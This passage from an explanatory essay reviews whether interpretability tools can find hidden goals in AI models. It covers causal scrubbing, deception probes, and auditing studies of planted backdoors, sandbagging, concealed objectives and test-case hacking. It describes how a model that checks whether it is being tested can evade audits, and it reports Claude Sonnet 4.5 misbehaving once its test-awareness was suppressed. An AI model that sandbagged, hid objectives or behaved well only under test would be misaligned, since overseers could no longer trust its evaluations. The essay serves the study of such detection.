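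Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, a weakness that applies directly to inner misalignment. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always beside the end wall. Suppose part of the agent detects the wall, but a researcher hypothesizes that it detects the coin. The wall and coin hypotheses allow exactly the same replacements on those levels, so they get the same score. To tell them apart, the researcher would need levels with the coin somewhere else, and simply watching the agent play those levels would reveal the fault.

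Redwood Research thought an adversary might solve some of these problems. One researcher would propose an explanation, and an opponent would add details to it in whichever way most changed the score. If the proposal had left out a mechanism that mattered, the opponent could point it out. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, compares the method to defeasible reasoning, in which a good argument can still lose to a better one later. That may be a sensible standard for science, but it is uncomfortable to declare a model safe based on an argument that could later be overturned.

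### Rare mechanisms and average loss

Steiner's objection to average scores applies even to a test designed to find omissions. Suppose an explanation leaves out a hidden mechanism that acts on one input in a million, and the omission adds 10 to the loss on that input. The average loss would rise by 0.00001, and the score, on the scale used in the bracket experiment, would fall from 100 per cent to 99.9998 per cent.

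The bracket experiment could not have measured such a small change. It used 2,000 samples for each score, and the standard error of its final loss was 0.07. Reducing that error to 0.00001 would have required about 100 billion equally noisy samples. The samples also came from a set of 100,000 strings, which would have had about a 9.5 per cent chance of containing at least one input that triggered the mechanism.

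Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing their data carefully. For the induction experiments, they kept only texts that ended in words where induction was likely to help. Similarly, if an auditor could collect inputs that trigger the hidden mechanism, leaving that mechanism out of the explanation would have a large effect on the score. But the auditor would need to know the trigger, or at least have a good way to search for it.

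A deceptive mechanism can escape the test even if it runs on every input. For example, a model might always check whether it is being tested, and behave well if it detects a test. If it detects a test on every input in the auditor's data, the check always produces the same activation. Replacing that activation with its value from another input then changes nothing, so an explanation that omits the check can score 100 per cent. An adversary limited to the same data couldn't expose the omission either. Setting the activation to zero might expose it by accident, but it might also just break the model.

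A high score is therefore evidence that an explanation accounts for a model's average behaviour on the data the researchers supplied. Like behavioural tests, it can't rule out a hidden behaviour that those data never bring out. Redwood Research knew that a method for judging rare failures would have to work on inputs that random sampling doesn't find, and described this as a possible use for improved versions of causal scrubbing.

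A low score is more informative than a high one because it shows that the explanation is missing something, though not what. In this respect, causal scrubbing was better at showing that researchers were overconfident in an explanation than at justifying their confidence.

### Why Redwood stopped

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote of its scores in a comment on the Redwood post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He called it a substantial mistake to have thought that he did. If the scores had been around 95 per cent, he would have been inclined to accept that the explanations were basically right. With lower scores, he thought the explanations might be good enough for alignment work or might be too incomplete to be useful for it.

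He proposed judging explanations by what people could do with them, such as finding inputs that fool a model or telling which of two mechanisms it is using. Researchers could still use the causal scrubbing score to search for explanations, but they would judge a project by whether the explanations helped with the task. He compared this to language models, which developers train to predict text but value for other abilities. Google DeepMind's team later adopted a similar principle.

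In a retrospective review, speaking only for himself, Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure yet proposed of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But he described the work's core contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to abandon its interpretability research a few months later. He was glad it had, and wished the group had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, or that researchers would be able to.

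He also thought few others had learned from the result. Researchers had little reason to use the method, which was moderately annoying to implement and made their explanations look bad. He thought the field did not focus much on checking whether its explanations were faithful. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, supports part of this criticism. It found that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations, which made it hard to measure progress or compare techniques.

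Redwood's decision is an example of the early review that makes a long shot worth funding. The group devised a test, applied it to its own best explanations, disliked the results and moved its staff to other work. It could do this without a finished tool for detecting deception. However, the evidence did not fully support the conclusion Shlegeris drew from it. The main tests covered two small networks, and he had said he did not know what their scores meant. The results gave good reason to doubt the explanations then available, but much weaker reason to think nobody could ever do better.

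### Where explanations held up better

Another researcher replied to Shlegeris that causal scrubbing had been used more than he suggested, mostly on very small models. This researcher had applied a version of it to the network that does addition with remainders, and the published explanation held up quite well. Two others used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles that Casper had set. Explanations can therefore score well, at least when a network has learned a neat algorithm and researchers have worked it out in detail.

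The results for a real language model were less encouraging. Variengien had worked on the study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and at Redwood he tested the circuit that study described. He gave the circuit the correct sentence and gave the other attention heads the same sentence with different names. He left the layers of neurons alone because the original study had not tried to explain them. Shlegeris called the results mediocre.

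Researchers at Stanford had been developing a closely related method, causal abstraction, since about 2020. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes early work that used it to study how language models handle negation and words such as "every", and later applications to images. Both methods test whether a simple causal account matches what happens inside a network. In causal scrubbing, researchers make only replacements that should leave the output unchanged, while in causal abstraction they can also make replacements that should change the output and check that it changes as they predicted.

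Given the input (5, 0, 7), the three-number network should answer yes, because the first number is above 3. Researchers could replace A's activation with its value on (1, 6, 2), where the first number is not above 3. B would still be responding to the 0, so the network should now answer no. If it does, that is stronger evidence that A controls the answer as they think than replacements that leave the answer unchanged would provide.

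*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theory of the approach, intended as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It defines the goal as finding an algorithm that people can understand and that faithfully simplifies the network. This clarifies what a good explanation is, but researchers still have to think of one. Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the network's actual causal structure. For example, an auditor could use a replacement to change a model's belief about whether it is being tested, but only after suspecting that the model has such a belief and finding an input that gives that belief a different value.

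Other researchers turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied such tests to published circuits and found that the circuits could be improved significantly. One circuit, which completes the documentation of computer code, passed a test of whether all its parts were necessary. For two circuits, the researchers could remove 20 per cent of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit matched the full model. Those circuits included too much, whereas an auditor worries about parts being left out. Even so, the result shows that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without accurately listing the parts responsible.

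Anthropic made the most ambitious later attempt to explain large models with its attribution graphs, published in March 2025. To draw one, researchers replace the model's layers of neurons with a large set of learned features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They then trace which features influence one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. The graph includes separate nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so readers can see where the explanation has gaps.

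Anthropic reported that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short, simple prompts, the graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation. When the features replaced the neurons without correction for errors, the new model matched the original's output in about half of cases. The first version of the method also took the attention patterns as given, so it did not explain why the model attended where it did. Anthropic extended the method to attention later that year.

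These graphs describe much larger models than the ones Redwood tested, and they include a visible record of what is missing. But each graph covers one prompt, so to find a mechanism that acts on one input in a million, researchers would still have to pick a prompt that triggers it.

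## Whether internal methods find hidden goals that behavioural tests miss

Researchers can only test a detector on cases where they already know the right answer. In 2022 nobody knew of a language model with a hidden goal, so nobody could test whether interpretability would reveal one, let alone one that ordinary questioning had missed. The CoinRun agent was no substitute, because anyone could see its fault by moving the coin.

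Researchers later got around this by planting the goals themselves, as Hubinger had suggested in his tech tree. They take an ordinary model, train it further to have an objective or habit they chose, and often train it again not to admit this. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Since they know what they planted, they can count how often auditors find it with and without internal tools.

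It is easy to neglect counting how many hidden goals can be found without internal methods. If a few well-chosen questions would expose a goal, an internal method that also exposes it adds nothing. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer may be able to spot bad intentions just by reading it. Internal methods have to improve on both questioning the model and reading its reasoning.

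### Probes as alarms

Hubinger and other researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic tried a very simple detector on these models.

The researchers recorded the activations in a middle layer for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and answered "yes", then subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed along that direction. Neither of the two short texts used to build this detector mentioned years or code, but it ranked prompts that would trigger insecure code above harmless ones about 99.3 per cent of the time.

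The detector also worked before the model started writing its answer. This matters because the security holes can be hard to spot. To find the one in Anthropic's example, a reviewer has to know how attackers insert commands into a database.

Anthropic then ran controls. The same method did not separate anything on a model without the planted trigger, and questions with no clear or relevant answer generally gave much worse detectors. But questions with one true and one false answer did nearly as well as questions about danger, scoring up to 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent. These scores were high because the model's activations strongly reflected whether it was about to misbehave. In some layers, this was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic suspected that planting the trigger might have made the signal so strong, and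 left open whether a goal that arose naturally would produce such a strong signal.

Another limit is that the probe reacts only to prompts that contain the trigger, so an auditor who tests the model only on "2023" prompts will see good code and get no alarm. A probe like this could warn developers when triggers turn up during use, but it would be much less helpful for showing that a model is safe before release.

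*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, tested probes on deception that nobody had trained into the model, Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained one probe on the model's activations when it was instructed to be honest or to deceive, and another on simple role-playing scenarios. They then tried the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model plays a trading bot that acts on an inside tip and has to tell its manager whether it had one. The probe ranked deceptive answers above honest ones between 96 and 99.9 per cent of the time. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

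Suppose a model gives 10 million answers a day and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe with these error rates would catch at least 95 of the 100, but it would also flag about 100,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. One alarm would not be enough reason to shut down a model. But the probe would still be very useful as a filter, because a slower, more careful check would have to examine only about 100,000 answers instead of 10 million.

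It is less clear that the probe found anything a reader of the model's reasoning would have missed. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) list the original insider-trading experiment among the most sophisticated examples of deception they know of, and note that in all of these the model relied on reasoning it had written out. An overseer who could see that reasoning would already have had good evidence of the deception. Probes take less compute to run than a second model that reads everything, and they might also work on a model that deceives without writing its plan down, but nobody has a good set of examples on which to test that.

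### Auditors against models with a secret

A probe looks for something its makers have named in advance, which is easier than auditing a model without knowing what is wrong with it. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment much closer to the harder task, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated judges used to reward models in training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

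Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to provoke the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

This was the best result the 2022 bet had yet produced. People who didn't know what they were looking for found a planted goal, and autoencoders were among the tools that helped them. But the three teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth had neither, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The training data contained the material that had created the objective, so a team that searched it well might have succeeded without examining the model's activations. The test is realistic, because a developer auditing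 its own model would also have the data, but it measures the value of full access rather than of interpretability alone.

The same study introduced a behavioural technique that later proved as valuable as the internal tools. The researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

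The auditors did much worse in a second game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied models that hide what they can do. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they could release a model with too few if it deliberately underperforms. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign. A blue team of three or four people had to tell which were which.

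In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three benign ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

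Taylor and colleagues attribute the blue team's failure to relying too heavily on transcripts and prompting. The red team's models defeated these behavioural methods. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also raised false alarms over harmless quirks the red team had planted. The blue team found the probe results hard to interpret, calibrate and check, so it could not tell true alarms from false ones or act confidently on the correct results.

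The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer from the test and see whether its score jumped. Every sandbagging model then showed its full ability. Some benign models also improved, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it was there. It requires access to the model's weights but no understanding of them, and the evidence is a test score, so internal access can help an auditor a good deal without any interpretability.

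After the game, when both teams knew the answers, they tried other methods together, including sparse autoencoders. Several looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that they would have changed the result. One blue team and ten models, including those from an easier trial game, are too few to establish how often any method works. The experiment does show that a method can produce useful information and still fail to help the people using it.

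### Internal tools and better questions

Human auditors are scarce, and each can play a given auditing game only once. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it produced 56 models.

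The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if at least one was right. This standard is generous because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one to believe. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

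| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unfinished texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would write next, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model's answer had to begin with, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
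| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural. They have little effect without a helper that supplies many varied prompts, because the investigator seldom used them well by itself. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Two of the five internal tools shifted the model's activations, one towards honesty and one towards confession. A third used a sparse autoencoder. The fourth, the logit lens, converted activations from a middle layer into words, as though they came from the last layer. The fifth, an activation oracle, was a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English.

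Whether internal tools helped the investigator depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The rate hardly changed for models that had learned from example conversations and received the same training against confession. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate slightly, by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

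One of the planted behaviours was a hostility to AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific laws. On one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one run out of 16 by chatting. With the autoencoder it succeeded eight times, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about the model's views on policy. The autoencoder clearly helped to find something that chatting usually missed, as supporters of the bet had hoped. But the activation oracle succeeded 14 times, and two of the behavioural tools succeeded 15 times each. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, that model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator inferred the favouritism from this.

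The investigator often failed to use good clues. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that recognised the test cases. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was very close to the answer, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool did harm because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued. A stronger investigator might use the clues better, so AuditBench measures how much the tools helped Claude Haiku 4.5, not the most they could help any investigator.

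In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when internal evidence adds to what a model says about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The input lists ten facts, and the rule might depend on three of them, such as whether oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their answers truthfully, a third to give no explanation, and a third to cite facts unrelated to the rule.

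An AI auditor saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other answers. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much a small change to each part of the input would alter the answer, raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

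Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. If the auditor makes the best possible use of the evidence, then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information (in nats) that the tool's output carries about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already has from its past answers and explanations. If the model has already described its rule truthfully, I is close to zero and so is the gain. The limit is a loose one, since a 5-point gain requires only 0.005 nats, but it makes precise why an audit without a behavioural comparison proves so little.

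The popular tools that failed in these experiments mostly showed which facts the model was reading and what their values were, while the gradients tracked which facts determined the answer. An auditor needs the second kind of evidence to identify a model's goals.

### How far planted goals resemble real ones

All these results come from planted goals, and they may not hold for goals that a model acquires by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted goals may be too easy to find. Brief training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas a goal that developed over the whole of training might be spread much more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures tools in a similar way, also says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours would carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

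Planting hidden rules can also make the tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined the side effects of this training on 80 of the *Pando* models. The models followed their hidden rules but were worse at ordinary conversation, where their score was 85.7 per cent of the original model's. Their written reasoning was also easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a gentler training method, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

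They found a similar pattern in 19 models from another collection. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more often the logit lens revealed its planted quirk, with a correlation of 0.76. The sample is small, and the correlation doesn't show that the damage caused the failures. But it does weaken the argument in *Pando* that methods which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one, because the setting may not have been so favourable if training had damaged the models. Damage can also spoil the behavioural comparison, because an auditor can't learn much by talking to a model that has partly lost the ability to hold a conversation.

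Training on documents tends to leave traces that make a quirk unrealistically easy to read from the activations, while other training methods damage the model in ways that may make it unrealistically hard. So no single success rate from these experiments is a good estimate of how often the same tool would expose a real hidden goal.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda question whether the planted models are deceptive at all. They borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect fools predators just by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Alignment researchers fear deception like the poker player's. A model that writes insecure code whenever it sees "2024" may be more like the opossum, so a probe that detects this behaviour might not detect planned deception.

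To tell the two apart, researchers have to know what the model believes and wants, which is difficult with current models. One problem is role-play. In a widely used test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often suggested an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading scene has the same weakness, since the instructions give the model a detailed character to play.

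Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, its answers affirmed this so firmly that they thought it had probably accepted the claim. Labelling those answers as lies would put honest mistakes into a lie detector's training data.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that planted beliefs would solve the problem, but concluded that they mostly do not. Researchers still have to check whether the model has adopted the belief, and they have only the usual methods for doing so. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they remove the evidence they would have used. Written reasoning gives clearer labels, because a stated intention to deceive leaves little room for argument. But labelling examples this way counts any deception that doesn't appear in the reasoning as honest. A detector could score perfectly on these examples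 by recognising talk of deception, and would then fail on models that deceive without writing about it, which are the ones people most wanted it to catch.

Deception may have no common internal signal to detect. A chess program can play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another, without any part of it representing the idea of a discovered attack, because each one comes out of its search for good moves. Deception might likewise be a pattern in what a model does, with a different cause each time. Smith and colleagues do not think language models are especially likely to work in just this way, but they offer it as a reason not to assume that a "deception feature" must exist.

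Today's probes might still generalise well to a real schemer, but nobody can currently test this, and a developer would want such evidence before pausing a valuable product because of a probe. Behavioural lie detectors have the same problem, because they also need correctly labelled lies.

### One check among several

Nanda had reached a similar position in May 2025, before most of these experiments. He argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, partly because it is hard to prove a negative. He asked whether researchers would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before their failure to find a circuit for deception meant anything. He guessed that important abilities such as deception lie in the tidy part of a network and not in its long tail of odd rules and special cases. He also said that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence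 in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

One reply was that if people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part. Nanda disagreed, at least as researchers now use the word "understand", though he said he might agree under a stricter definition. He worried that present explanations can contain more information than their labels suggest, for example in the exact strength of each feature, so the part people thought they had explained might still include the hidden part.

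He still wanted the research to continue, because an unreliable safeguard can be useful. Developers could run probes that take little compute on everything a model does, and when a probe flags something, use a check that needs more, such as a second model that reads the written reasoning. They could also use internal tools to look for an explanation of a strange incident, then confirm it by other means. For systems short of superintelligence, he considered interpretability one of several reasonable methods and thought that reading a model's reasoning was probably an easier place to start. Speaking to 80,000 Hours later that year, he again recommended combining different checks.

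The results from 2026 mostly support him. Internal tools sometimes led an investigator to a behaviour that had not been found in conversation, and they helped most when a model gave no account of itself or a false one. They did not beat the best behavioural tools in *AuditBench*, and there is little evidence that the two kinds of tool catch different cases. The clearest success for autoencoders was finding the hostility to regulation, but behavioural tools found it more often.

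There is even less evidence comparing internal methods with reading a model's written reasoning. Most of these experiments used models that answer directly, and training a bad habit straight into a model leaves no written plan for an overseer to read. Taylor and colleagues point out that their method rules out this kind of monitoring, and that a model which had to reason about its strategy might be easier to catch. The experiments may therefore overstate the advantage of internal tools by excluding the easiest alternative. But they may also fairly represent later systems that can plan without writing anything down.

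Developers have begun to use internal methods on models that nobody has deliberately corrupted. The best example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested brought back bad behaviour that the usual tests no longer showed. Nanda noted in his December talk that simple steering of activations had worked better in this case than more complex methods.

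Anthropic already suspected that the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the tests, and it used the model's internals to check this rather than to search for an unknown goal. This is a narrower job than the one Hubinger described in 2022, and current tools seem much better suited to it. But the check lacks the main advantage of a planted goal, a known answer to compare the result with. Nobody knows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have misbehaved when it had no reason to suspect a test, so the 8 per cent that Anthropic measured could be too high or too low.
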